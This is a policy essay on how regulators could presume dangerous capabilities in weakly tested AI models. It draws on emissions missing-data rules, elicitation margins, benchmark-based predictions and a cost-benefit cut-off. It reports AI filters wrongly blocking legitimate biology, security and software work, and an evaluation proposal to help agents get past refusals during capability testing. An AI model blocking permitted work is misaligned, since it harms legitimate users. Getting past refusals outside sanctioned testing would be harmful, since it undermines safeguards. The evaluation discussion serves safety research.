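If METR is right, the August report understated a capability, which is the kind of error a conservative estimate is supposed to prevent. Emissions rules would reject such a figure or add a margin to it. The Code, which Anthropic has signed, similarly requires safety margins to take account of how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. A company that understated a capability in August should therefore add a larger margin to its next estimate, though it still decides how much larger.

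### Who has to prove what

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, relies on disclosure. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a policy that explains how they set and assess capability thresholds, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. They must also disclose how far they used outside evaluators. The state can fine a company that breaks its own policy or makes misleading statements, but a company that promises little testing can comply by doing little. The law has no rule for what to assume about a model that was weakly tested.

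The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state would have had to prove that a release was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that weakened it and brought it close to California's approach. The signed law requires companies to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in most cases in California.

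Anthropic's bill would let the government block a model, which neither state law does, but would make that power difficult to use. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web's report, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government would first have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws, which it described as "not precise enough".

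The burden of proof decides the outcome only when the evidence is unclear, as it often is in capability testing. For example, the model in AISI's illustration scores 17% against a threshold of 20% but might reach 30% with more tokens.

- Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the company would have to ask whether 17% was sufficiently far below the threshold. It probably was not, so the stronger safeguards would apply.
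- Under the EU code of practice, the company would add a margin for under-elicitation. A margin of three points or more would take the model to the threshold, while a smaller one would clear it. If the AI Office had doubts, it could run the test again with a larger budget.
- In California, the company could publish a summary of the result and release the model, provided that this was consistent with its own policy.
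- Under Anthropic's bill, the government would have to persuade a court that a catastrophe was imminent, although the only published score was below the company's own threshold.

If the company had never run the test, its 2025 policy would still have required the safeguards, because the company would have had no finding that the model was well below the threshold. Under the bill, skipping the test would help the company, because the government would have no score to show the court. The government would have to gather its own evidence about a model that the company understands far better. An operator would get the same advantage if regulators recorded zero emissions whenever a meter was broken.

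The EU's presumption puts the burden of proof on the developer only until the model is tested, and the regulator bears it after that. The developer has to prove that its model does not belong in the strictest class, and satisfy itself before release that the risks are acceptable. The AI Office can force a developer to add safeguards after its own evaluation only if it shows that the evaluation raised a serious and substantiated concern.

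### Scorecards that count only what companies publish

Independent graders of AI companies often treat missing information as a missing safeguard. The Future of Life Institute's table of companies' risk policies lists "No safety framework publicly found" for three companies. This wording allows for a private policy, but a company that has one gets the same entry as a company with no policy.

The Future of Life Institute also compares companies with the EU code of practice, whether or not they have signed it. Its *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) sets out what eight companies reported about elicitation. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it records flexible token limits in hacking tests and some pass@5 results, which count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A model with a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has a pass@5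 score of 67%, so readers need to know which score a company reports. A company gets no credit for a good method that it does not disclose. The institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) makes a similar comparison for testing by outsiders before release.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the written policies of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. This is a good way to find out what companies have committed to do, but it cannot show whether a company ran a test that its policy never mentioned or skipped one that it promised.

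A low grade hurts a company's reputation somewhat but does not require it to add safeguards. Companies also have legitimate reasons to keep some results private, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a biological task could be dangerous. The Code lets signatories remove such details from the summaries they publish, while the AI Office receives a fuller report. A regulator could therefore have the data that a scorecard marks as missing. The scorecard's assumption is too harsh for a company that tests carefully and publishes almost nothing, but the company can correct it by publishing a summary.

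## How a conservative default for untested capabilities could be calculated

Emissions rules specify which measurements a plant must report, how to count the missing ones, and a formula for filling the gaps, which often gives higher estimates as more data is missing. A regulator could follow the same steps to set a default for a hazardous capability that a developer has tested badly or not at all.

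The rule below is modelled on the emissions precedents. Nobody has adopted it, and only some of its parts have a published source in AI. In an example protocol for testing autonomous abilities, METR (2024) advised testers to treat a model as above a threshold if they cannot show that it is below, and to adjust its score for elicitation they have not tried. The EU's code of practice already accepts results from a similar model for one purpose. It also recognises the precautionary principle for risks that poor or missing data leave only partly assessed, but gives no number for it (Future of Life Institute, *Safety & Security Chapter*). The coverage ratio, the ladder of surrogates and the cut-offs between its rungs are invented here, and a regulator would have to choose its own.

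### Which tests are due, and how many count

For AI, the equivalent of a monitoring plan is a list of required tests for each hazard. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes how to get from a hazard to its tests. A red team works out how someone could cause unacceptable harm with an unrestricted version of the model. It then designs proxy tasks that a model would need to be able to do to carry out the plan. The developer has to show that the model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning on similar ones, and that it will keep failing them for as long as it is in use. The method relies on the red team being about as inventive as the people who might misuse the model.

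Which tests are on the list matters as much as how many are completed. Epoch AI judged the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative about biological risk than two other common tests, because it measures the practical know-how needed to create an animal pathogen. One of the others, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of textbook-style questions. A developer that wrote its own list could fill it with textbook-style tests and report excellent coverage.

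A test on the list should count only if the testers tried hard enough. METR's working standard is whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the score. Its testers adjust the prompts, tools and fine-tuning on one set of tasks and measure the model on another. They also read the records of failed runs to rule out faults in the setup, and they allow a computing budget of at least twice what a person would cost for the same task.

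The last condition is demanding for long tasks. For a 20-hour attack such as AISI's "The Last Ones", an expert at $100 an hour would cost $2,000, so the model's budget would be $4,000. That would pay for 400 runs at AISI's average of $10 for a run of up to 50 million tokens.

The coverage ratio is then

coverage ratio = required tests that meet the elicitation standard / required tests × 100

Suppose the list for hacking has 20 tests. A developer skips two and runs four with too few tokens, so 14 count and its coverage is 70%. Coverage has to be calculated separately for each hazard, because a developer that ran all 20 hacking tests properly and none of the 20 biology tests would have 50% coverage overall without having tested the model's biology capabilities.

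The ratio is modeled on monitor data availability but is cruder, because a developer can choose which test to skip and may skip the hardest one. A regulator could address this by marking a few tests as essential and giving a developer that skips any of them no better than the middle rung of the ladder. The ratio also changes in large steps when the list is short. With ten tests, skipping one lowers the ratio by ten percentage points, so a 95% cut-off would have the same effect as requiring all ten.

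The regulator would also need someone to check the count. Brundage and colleagues propose graded "AI Assurance Levels" for outside audits. A regulator could accept a developer's own count for the lower rungs but require an audit at a set assurance level before allowing the mildest rung.

### The ladder

| Coverage for the hazard | Value for each missing result | Emissions counterpart |
|---|---|---|
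| 90% or more | A tested sibling's result on the same test | Hours on either side of a gap |
| 70% to below 90% | The sibling's result plus an elicitation margin | Weaker second source plus a margin |
| 40% to below 70% | A prediction from general benchmarks plus 2σ | Correlated quantity plus 2σ |
| Above 0% to below 40% | The highest result of any comparable model | Highest recent reading |
| 0% | The top capability threshold | Maximum potential concentration |

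A sibling is a model from the same developer with closely related training, such as the previous version or a smaller one. If a developer has no tested sibling, it moves down to the first rung for which it has evidence. If a test was run but fell short of the standard, the default still cannot be lower than its score.

As it stands, a developer could exploit the ladder by testing less. Suppose a sibling scored 50% and the elicitation margin is 8 points, so a developer with 72% coverage must enter 58%. If the next rung down, the prediction plus 2σ, comes to 52%, the developer could lower its figure by dropping a test. The EU tracks have a similar flaw. The American rules avoid it within their upper bands by taking "whichever is higher". The ladder needs the same clause, so that each rung uses the higher of its own value and the value from the rung above.

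### Are siblings good enough?

Real results give a rough check on the top two rungs. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists scores on CyScenarioBench, a set of end-to-end hacking scenarios from the company Irregular. Claude Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of its runs, Claude Mythos Preview 29.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 16.6%. If Anthropic had never run the test on Mythos 5, the ladder would have given the following default values.

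| Sibling | Sibling's result | With an 8-point margin | Actual result for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 29.2% | 37.2% | 36.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 16.6% | 24.6% | 36.7% |

Without the margin, the sibling's result was too low both times, and adding the margin fixed this only for the closer sibling. Three models on one benchmark prove little, but they suggest that a developer should have to use the strongest tested sibling. The top rung, which adds no margin, looks too lenient for a model meant to improve on its predecessor.

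Two versions of a model with the same name can differ in capability. An early checkpoint (a copy saved during development) of Mythos Preview never finished AISI's industrial network, "Cooling Tower". AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later checkpoint finished it in three out of ten attempts. According to Epoch AI, the early version was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the version that Anthropic's partners received was clearly better.

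The 8 points come from an experiment in which METR (2024) tried to find out how large an elicitation margin should be. It ran successive versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming, research questions and a few hacking exercises. The model succeeded on 5% of the tasks before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions and on 30% afterward. METR then added better tools and prompts, and had the model propose eight actions at each step and take the one that a second model rated highest. These changes raised the success rate to 38%.

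The 8-point increase was not statistically significant, so the true gain from METR's work might have been zero or much larger than 8 points. A conservative margin would cover the larger gain. METR gives both rates an uncertainty of about 6 points. If the two errors were unrelated, the gain would be 8 ± 8.5 points, and the margin would have to be about 16 points to cover the upper end.

METR says its estimate could be too high, partly because it chose tasks of a difficulty likely to show differences between agents. The estimate could also be too low, because METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public service and the tasks did not focus on dangerous skills. The experiment is also from 2024, and on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026, the choice of setup alone changed one model's score by 36 to 80 points.

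A developer could measure its own margin instead of borrowing one. If a sibling model scored 30% with a quick setup and 41% with a thorough one, the margin would be 11 points, and the developer would add that to any quick result for the new model. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens, so even this margin would tend to be slightly too small.

### An illustrative calculation

The middle rung does more work than the others, because it applies to a developer that has tested some of a hazard and has no close sibling. The numbers in this example are invented. A regulator has set a threshold of 55% on a hacking test that the developer has not run. From the model's scores on general benchmarks, such as mathematics, programming and science questions, the best prediction for the missing score is 42%. When analysts used the same method on models that had taken the hacking test, the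 errors had a standard deviation (σ) of 9 points. The surrogate value is

42 + 2 × 9 = 60%.

That is above 55%, so the regulator presumes that the model has the capability, and the safeguards for that threshold apply until the developer runs the test. If more data brought σ down to 5 points, the surrogate would be

42 + 2 × 5 = 52%,

and there would be no presumption. The model is the same in both cases. The tipping point is a σ of 6.5 points, half the distance between the prediction and the threshold.

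The presumption reflects uncertainty about the model's capability, and it will often be wrong. If prediction errors follow a bell curve, a model with a predicted score of 42% and a σ of 9 has about a 7% chance of actually scoring above 55%. The rule still presumes the capability, because a 2σ margin allows only about a 2% chance. With a σ of 5, the chance is about 0.5%, so the rule would not presume the capability.

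Both values of σ are realistic. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which covered only 23% of the possible combinations. They built BenchPress, a program that estimates the missing scores from two numbers for each model. The first is close to general ability, and the second describes the kind of task the model is relatively good at.

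The experiment closest to a regulator's problem tested the program on 27 models, one at a time, using only data on models released earlier and a few of the new model's scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

Those medians understate the method's error because they count each known score as a prediction with no error. The models in the data have about 31 scores each on average. If a model has 30 scores and ten are known, a third of the counted predictions have zero error, so only a quarter of the real predictions have errors smaller than the reported median of 2.6 points. In a normal distribution, a quarter of errors are smaller than 0.32 standard deviations (σ), so σ is about 2.6 / 0.32 = 8 points. The same correction gives about 9 points with five known scores and 14 with one.

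So a developer with five general scores would be close to the example's first case, and running five more general benchmarks would hardly help, while better evidence about the hacking test itself would help more. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that predictions improve when many models have taken the target benchmark, when scores on another benchmark correlate closely with it, and when the data include a model similar to the new one. In an easier experiment, where the program could also learn from other recent models, the 60% of predictions with the lowest estimated risk had a median error of 3.1 points, which corresponds to a σ of about 4.6.

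The errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large misses are more common than on a bell curve, so a 2σ margin would be too small more than 2% of the time. It would be safer to sort the past errors and add the one that covers 95% of cases. Zeng and Papailiopoulos calibrate 90% prediction intervals in a similar way. If a 90% interval misses equally often on both sides, its upper end is high enough 95% of the time, which is how the European Commission interprets "conservative" for emissions.

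### Do general benchmarks predict hazardous ones?

Predicting a model's dangerous capabilities from general benchmarks assumes that models good at ordinary tasks are also good at dangerous ones, which is probably true in general. Epoch AI compared how its benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.68 even between benchmarks on different subjects. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) puts models that have taken different tests on a single scale. For each benchmark, Epoch AI publishes a curve that converts a model's position on its general scale into an expected score. Once enough models had taken a hazardous test, an analyst could use such a curve to predict an untested model's score.

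Predictions can have a good deal of error even when the correlation is high. At a correlation of r, the standard deviation of the prediction error, σ, is √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the scores. The general index correlates with single benchmarks at a median of 0.90, with a range of 0.46 to 0.96. If models' scores on a hacking test have a standard deviation of 20 points, σ is about 9 points at a correlation of 0.90 and about 18 at 0.46. The index includes the single benchmarks it was compared with, which makes the correlations higher than they would be for a test outside it.

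Benchmarks agree partly because newer models are better at nearly everything, so any two benchmarks that span several years will rank models similarly. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations that had all taken the same twelve benchmarks. One general factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks had in common, but its share fell to about 60% after Zhu removed the effect of release date. A regulator has to judge a new model against others from the same few months, among which release date does not help predict scores.

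Zhu also found that several factors predicted a held-out benchmark modestly better than one general index when using the simple linear methods that fitted best. The single index predicted it better when using tree-based methods, which split the data into branches. A developer allowed to choose the method after seeing the results could pick whichever one kept its model under the threshold.

None of Zhu's twelve benchmarks measures a hazard, and there is little public evidence on tests that do. CyberGym, in which models write code to trigger known software flaws, was among the five benchmarks at one extreme of Zeng and Papailiopoulos's second number. General ability alone would therefore not fully predict a model's CyberGym score.

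Few models have taken some of the relevant tests. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) tried to predict results on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and RE-Bench, which measures AI research skill, but had METR's scores for only eight frontier models. Results from so few models can be badly misleading. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), the correlation between models' general knowledge and how reliably they recognised harmless behaviour as harmless was 0.85 across the first nine models and 0.16 across twenty. Recognising harmless behaviour is a test of judgement rather than hazardous skill, but a σ calculated from eight or nine models would be just as unstable.

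Sudden jumps in capability are the other danger. Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. A prediction of Mythos Preview's hacking ability based on its release date would have been much too low. Its general scores might have given some warning, but BenchPress is unreliable for models without a close peer in the data, which may well include the first model to make such a jump. The prediction rung is therefore safest for models somewhat behind the leaders, and a regulator could reasonably exclude any model that sets a record on the general scale.

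### Thresholds written in words

Real thresholds are seldom test scores like the 55% in the example, and no score corresponds automatically to OpenAI's "High" level in biology. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), most of the work in an inability argument is justifying the thresholds and showing that the tests are valid. METR faced the same problem in 2024 and said it had no mapping from scores to safeguards that it felt able to defend.

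METR did offer a scale on which such a mapping could rest. It sorts tasks into levels by how long they take a person, and each level covers tasks four times as long as the one before. A model's average success rates on the levels add up to a total L, and its time horizon in hours is

H = 4^L / 60.

A model with success rates of 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% on the first five levels, and none after that, has L = 3.34 and a horizon of about 1.7 hours. Adding a margin in levels multiplies the horizon, so a margin of half a level doubles it to 3.4 hours. METR committed only to a very cautious threshold of one hour, below which it thought a substantial risk of catastrophe from autonomous models was unlikely, even after a fourfold increase in effective compute.

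To apply the ladder to a verbal threshold, a regulator could agree in advance on a proxy score, such as 55% on a named test, and accept that it stands in for the real question. Alternatively, it could ask experts how likely the model is to have the capability, and presume that it does if the answer exceeds an agreed figure such as 5%. The second approach resembles the European Commission's advice to ask operators for a value they consider extremely unlikely. The method has to specify how to combine the experts' answers. If ten experts have a median of 4% and a highest answer of 30%, the model would be presumed to have the capability under the highest answer but not under the median.

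On a scale with only a few levels, the margin can be one whole level, so a new model would be rated "High" if its sibling was rated one level below. That is a much larger step than 2σ on a percentage scale, and it would be the same whether the sibling had barely missed "High" or was far from it.

### No maximum potential concentration

The strictest missing-data rule for American power plants bases its maximum value on the sulphur content of their fuel. Training computation is the closest equivalent to fuel for an AI model, but it doesn't set a maximum for capabilities because developers keep learning to get more capability from the same amount of computation.

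Test scores cannot exceed 100%, so a perfect score does not show the limit of a model's ability. AISI caps its standard hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Even with this cap, Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks that take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt. The longest task in the set takes 12 hours. Without the cap, AISI found success rates so high that time horizons "become impossible to calculate". AISI also found no plateau in its simulated networks that could serve as a ceiling.

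*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that testers of the most advanced models should look for the upper bound of what an agent can achieve, and that standard benchmarks are badly suited to finding it. It suggests letting people help an agent past obstacles unrelated to the skill being tested, such as a refusal or a website's check for robots. This raises the best observed result, though a better attempt might raise it further.

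The fourth rung, the highest result of any comparable model, is too low for the same reason. It is a safe figure for a model in the middle of the field, but not for one that breaks the record. Comparisons with peers can also inherit the peers' weaknesses. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found its model's knowledge of hacking at or below that of peer open models on a multiple-choice test. That result is useful only if the peers' own risks are known, and the question format leaves out most of what an attacker would do with the models.

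Because capabilities have no physical ceiling, the bottom rung must use a legal one, the highest threshold that the rules define. The default then depends on what the drafters happened to write. If the top level is "High", an untested model gets strong safeguards. If it is OpenAI's "Critical", the company's own policy would halt further development. A hobbyist's small model, untested because nobody considers it dangerous, would get the same default as an untested successor to Mythos 5.

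The rule therefore needs an entry condition, and the EU's computation threshold is an obvious candidate. Below 10^25 operations, the ladder would not apply unless the regulator designated the model individually. Above it, a regulator might prefer to replace the top threshold with an estimated ceiling, calculated by adding the largest elicitation gain recorded on that kind of test to the highest result of any model with similar training computation. With a highest result of 40% and a largest gain of 36 points, the ceiling would be 76%. This resembles calculating a boiler's maximum emissions from its fuel, except that a new training method could suddenly produce models that exceed the ceiling.

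### Notice, rebuttal and expiry

Developers need to commit to all of these choices in writing before the results are in. A convenient time is when signatories to the EU's code confirm their safety policy, which they must do within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before its release. The policy could name the required tests, the siblings, the prediction method and the way to calculate σ. If a developer later found a gap that the policy did not cover, it would have to propose a method and get it approved, as an EU operator does.

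The developer should then report each gap, the reason for it and the coverage ratio, and mark every score as coming from a test, a sibling model or a prediction. Under the current code, the public might never see this for the mildest rung, because models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer" are exempt from the public summaries, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Those are largely the models that would rely on a sibling's results.

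The developer could rebut the presumption at any time by running the missing test to the required standard. METR's protocol has a suitable rule for judging whether the result is clear enough. If the 95% interval around the score includes the threshold, the testers either run the tasks again or treat the model as above the threshold. If the model in the example succeeds in 48 of 100 independent attempts at the hacking test, the interval runs from about 38% to 58%, which includes the 55% threshold, so the presumption stands. If it succeeds in 192 of 400, the rate is still 48%, but the presumption no longer applies because the interval narrows to about 43% to 53%, entirely below the threshold.

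METR adds a correction for stopping early, because a developer that recalculated the interval after every ten attempts and stopped as soon as the interval cleared the threshold would sometimes succeed by luck. METR also expected that the right response to crossing a threshold would often be to pause and build a better test, instead of paying for safeguards against a risk that might not exist. A rebuttable default allows this, provided that the developer did not design the better test to produce the answer it wanted.

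Surrogates should also expire, and the speed of progress suggests how soon. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on beat that trend. At that rate, a sibling that was at the frontier six months ago lags a new frontier model in task length by a factor of 2^(6/4.7), or about 2.4. Progress would use up a margin that covers one doubling in less than five months. Surrogates for a model already in use could last longer, because an unmodified model can do more only through better elicitation. They would expire when the developer updates the model or someone publishes a markedly better way of getting results from it.

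## When presuming the capability is justified

A regulator can use a ranked list of surrogate scores to fill in a missing test result, but the list doesn't determine how much doubt should be enough to require safeguards. That depends on how bad it would be to restrict a harmless model or to leave a hazardous one unrestricted.

### The case for the presumption

Supporters of a presumption first point to who holds the information. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on states' duties under international law, draws on Judge Weeramantry's dissent at the International Court of Justice when New Zealand tried to reopen its case about nuclear tests. Weeramantry thought it logical to reverse the burden of proof when someone threatens irreversible damage, because that party may hold most of the information about the threat. The paper applies this reasoning to AI developers, since "they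 should fully understand the threat posed by their products" before selling them.

In practice, developers often don't understand what their models can do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that unexpected capabilities often come to light only after release, and that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. The argument for presuming the capability still works in a weaker form, because a developer has the model, the staff who built it and the records of its training, and so can find out more easily than anyone else.

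Supporters also argue that developers should not save money by leaving a capability untested. Suppose a test costs $2 million, safeguards cost $10 million, and there is an even chance that the test will find the capability. Without a presumption, a developer that tests spends $7 million on average (2 + 0.5 × 10), and one that doesn't test spends nothing. With a presumption, a developer that doesn't test spends $10 million on safeguards, so testing saves it $3 million on average.

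Presuming a capability can also be justified when wrongly ruling it out would do much more harm than wrongly assuming it. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company expected this to frustrate legitimate users but accepted it because misuse in biology "could potentially be catastrophic". Anthropic's tests had already found a dangerous capability. OpenAI reasoned similarly without such a finding when it switched on safeguards for ChatGPT agent, which it described as a "precautionary approach" (quoted by Bengio and colleagues).

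### The cut-off

The stakes argument can be turned into a rule. Let p be the chance that the model has the capability, C the cost of unneeded safeguards, and L the loss from a missed capability.

| Regulator's choice | Model lacks the capability (chance 1 − p) | Model has the capability (chance p) |
|---|---|---|
| Presume it | C | 0 |
| Don't presume it | 0 | L |

Safeguards inconvenience users even when they are needed, so L is the harm they would have prevented minus that inconvenience. Presuming costs (1 − p) × C on average, and not presuming costs p × L. The regulator should therefore presume the capability when p × L is larger than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as

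p > C / (C + L).

If missing a capability (L) is 50 times as bad as applying unneeded safeguards (C), then presuming the capability is justified when its probability is above C/(C + L) = 1/51, or about 2%.

This is standard decision theory. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) gives the same formula for deciding whether to trust a factory process to make a part correctly. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, states it as odds for AI models, so a developer with a loss ratio of 50 should release a model only if the odds of elevated risk are at most 1 to 50.

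In the last section's example, a model with a predicted score of 42% and a σ of 9 points had a 7% chance of exceeding the 55% threshold. If the regulator's cut-off is a 2% chance, it should presume the capability. With a σ of 5 points, the chance was 0.5%, so the regulator should not presume it.

The same formula shows how much more harmful than an overestimate an underestimate would have to be to justify a given safety margin. On a bell curve, a margin of two standard deviations is too small about 2.3% of the time, which is the right rate if an underestimate does about 43 times as much harm as an overestimate. The European Commission's reading of "conservative" allows underestimates 5% of the time, which fits a ratio of 19. Kyoto's reviewers allowed them about a quarter of the time, which fits a ratio of 3. An AI regulator that copied one of these margins would also be copying its ratio,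 which nobody chose with weapons in mind.

### Why people disagree about the cut-off

Most disputes about precaution in AI are about p or L. Hacking is the easier case because people have at least estimated the losses. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates the expected harm from misuse by multiplying the number of attacks by the chance that each succeeds and the harm from each success. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (90% confidence interval: $100 billion to $1 trillion). The FBI's complaint centre recorded only $16.6 billion of losses in 2024.

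Suppose a model without safeguards would raise those losses by 1% for a year, and safeguards would cost legitimate users $100 million. (Both figures are invented.)

| Yearly losses used | Loss from a missed capability | Cut-off for p |
|---|---|---|
| $16.6 billion (reported to the FBI) | $166 million | 38% |
| $100 billion (low estimate) | $1 billion | 9% |
| $500 billion (central estimate) | $5 billion | 2% |
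| $1 trillion (high estimate) | $10 billion | 1% |

Two regulators who agree that p is 5% would make opposite decisions if one used the central estimate and the other the low one. Anterola and colleagues treat the $500 billion as a rough anchor because it includes defence spending, and they call their own inputs illustrative.

For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any number. This is a problem for the presumption, because companies have most often acted on uncertainty in biology. Anyone who sets L for biology is judging how bad an attack would be and how much a model would add to its likelihood.

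If L were a million times C, the cut-off would be one in a million and the rule would presume every capability in every model. Extinction risk could make L that large. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. But that figure describes AI development as a whole. For a decision about one model, L should include only the part of the risk that this model's safeguards would remove, which is far smaller and much harder to estimate. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill one another. Someone with that worry could also choose a high L, since safeguards against misuse target harm that people cause.

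Defenders of open-weight models make a similar point about what counts as L. Kapoor and Bommasani (2024) argue that the relevant quantity is marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already cause with existing technology. For several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, they found existing research insufficient to estimate this risk. The US NTIA, in its report on open-weight models, also judged marginal risks and benefits extremely difficult to quantify.

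If attackers could do 45 of the 50 units of harm with a model they already have, L falls to 5 and the cut-off rises from 2% to 17%. This argument is good when the other model is as capable and as easy to obtain, but poor when nobody has properly tested either model, because the developer is then filling one data gap with another.

Release conditions also change L. Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by an exposure factor that equals 1 for a model anyone can use through the developer's servers. The factor is lower for a model limited to vetted customers and can be higher for open weights. At a factor of 0.2, an L of 50 becomes 10 and the cut-off rises to 9%. A developer could therefore avoid a presumption by limiting access until it has run the missing test.

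### What safeguards have cost so far

C is no better measured than L, but there is recent evidence that it can be large. Fable 5's filters, smaller AI systems that screen requests, sent requests to a less capable model when they detected biology. This affected people asking about lab results and symptoms as well as professional biologists. By August Anthropic had retrained the filters to recognise a wider range of harmless uses, which cut these fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

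Filters have hindered security work too. SC Media reported that those on another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, flagged teaching material on cybersecurity, computational work in structural biology and ordinary software development. Users filed more than 30 complaints on GitHub in April 2026 about harmless content that the filters had blocked. That count leaves out anyone who gave up without complaining. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* acknowledges that even the filters on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which target only weapons-related requests, can block legitimate ones.

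Blocking some legitimate requests is unavoidable, because a scientist and an attacker may ask the same thing. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* adds that an attacker can split a project into dozens of innocent-looking tasks. The rarity of attackers makes the problem worse. Suppose one biology request in 100,000 comes from someone planning an attack. A filter that catches 95% of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate ones would block about 1,000 legitimate requests for each malicious one it stops.

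Secrecy creates a separate problem. Fable 5 also had limits on helping people develop advanced AI models, and at first users could not see when those limits applied. Fortune (2026) reported protests from open-source researchers and from safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and made the limits visible, but warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the filters.

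These burdens are a reason not to presume a capability too readily, but the August update shows that C can fall quickly. If the burden on users fell in proportion to the number of blocked requests, C would drop from 1 to 0.15 and the cut-off from 2% to 0.3%. Better filters therefore justify presuming a capability on weaker evidence, but they take time to build. Anthropic estimated that waiting for much better ones would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months.

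### When nobody knows the odds

The rule needs a value for p, and there may be no reliable one for a new kind of model. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) discusses cases in which regulators can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities. One response is the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. An article in Lawfare applies this to AI and says it is widely held that precaution may be justified when a new technology creates a non-trivial risk of catastrophe.

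Sunstein has long been sceptical of precaution as a general principle, and in an essay on what he calls its paralysing effect he pointed out that "risks are on all sides of social situations". A filter on biology may stop a weapon but may also delay a vaccine, so a regulator cannot avoid risk by always choosing the filter. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) called the maximin rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, though attractive under a few conditions.

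The 2024 essay gives the example of a technology that would bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst, with unknown odds. Maximin rules it out, although most people would gladly take that risk. Someone who applied maximin to every conceivable catastrophe might also spend so much on the first few that nothing was left for more likely dangers that are still serious. Eliminating the worst cases from AI would mean giving up very large gains in health, safety and income.

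This is a strong case against banning AI models whenever someone can imagine a disaster, but a weaker one against a rebuttable presumption with limited consequences, largely for reasons Sunstein gives himself. He accepts maximin when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's and avoiding it sacrifices little. He also concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. A presumption sacrifices little if overturning it takes little time or money, and the test that overturns it replaces some of the uncertainty with evidence.

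Regulators also usually have some information. Sunstein recommends breakeven analysis when they can put limits on a probability or a benefit. If the cut-off is 2%, a regulator that believes p is between 3% and 30% should presume the capability, and one that believes p is between 0.1% and 1% should not. A regulator needs a finer estimate only if its range includes 2%.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, object to more than the arithmetic. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe an extraordinary government intervention as one that restricts people because of anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, burdens toolmakers rather than the people who misuse the tools, and bypasses normal lawmaking. A presumption of capability would do the first two, and would avoid the third if a legislature passed it.

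History supports critics of AI restrictions in at least one case. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later withdrew the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Critics also doubt that restrictions on AI can work. Nuclear controls rely on the difficulty of getting enriched uranium, whereas anyone with enough money can learn to build a model, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. They would rather work on resilience, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping schools, hospitals and power grids find their own security flaws. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, go further, arguing that resilience "must become central" because they expect very capable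 models to remain widely available.

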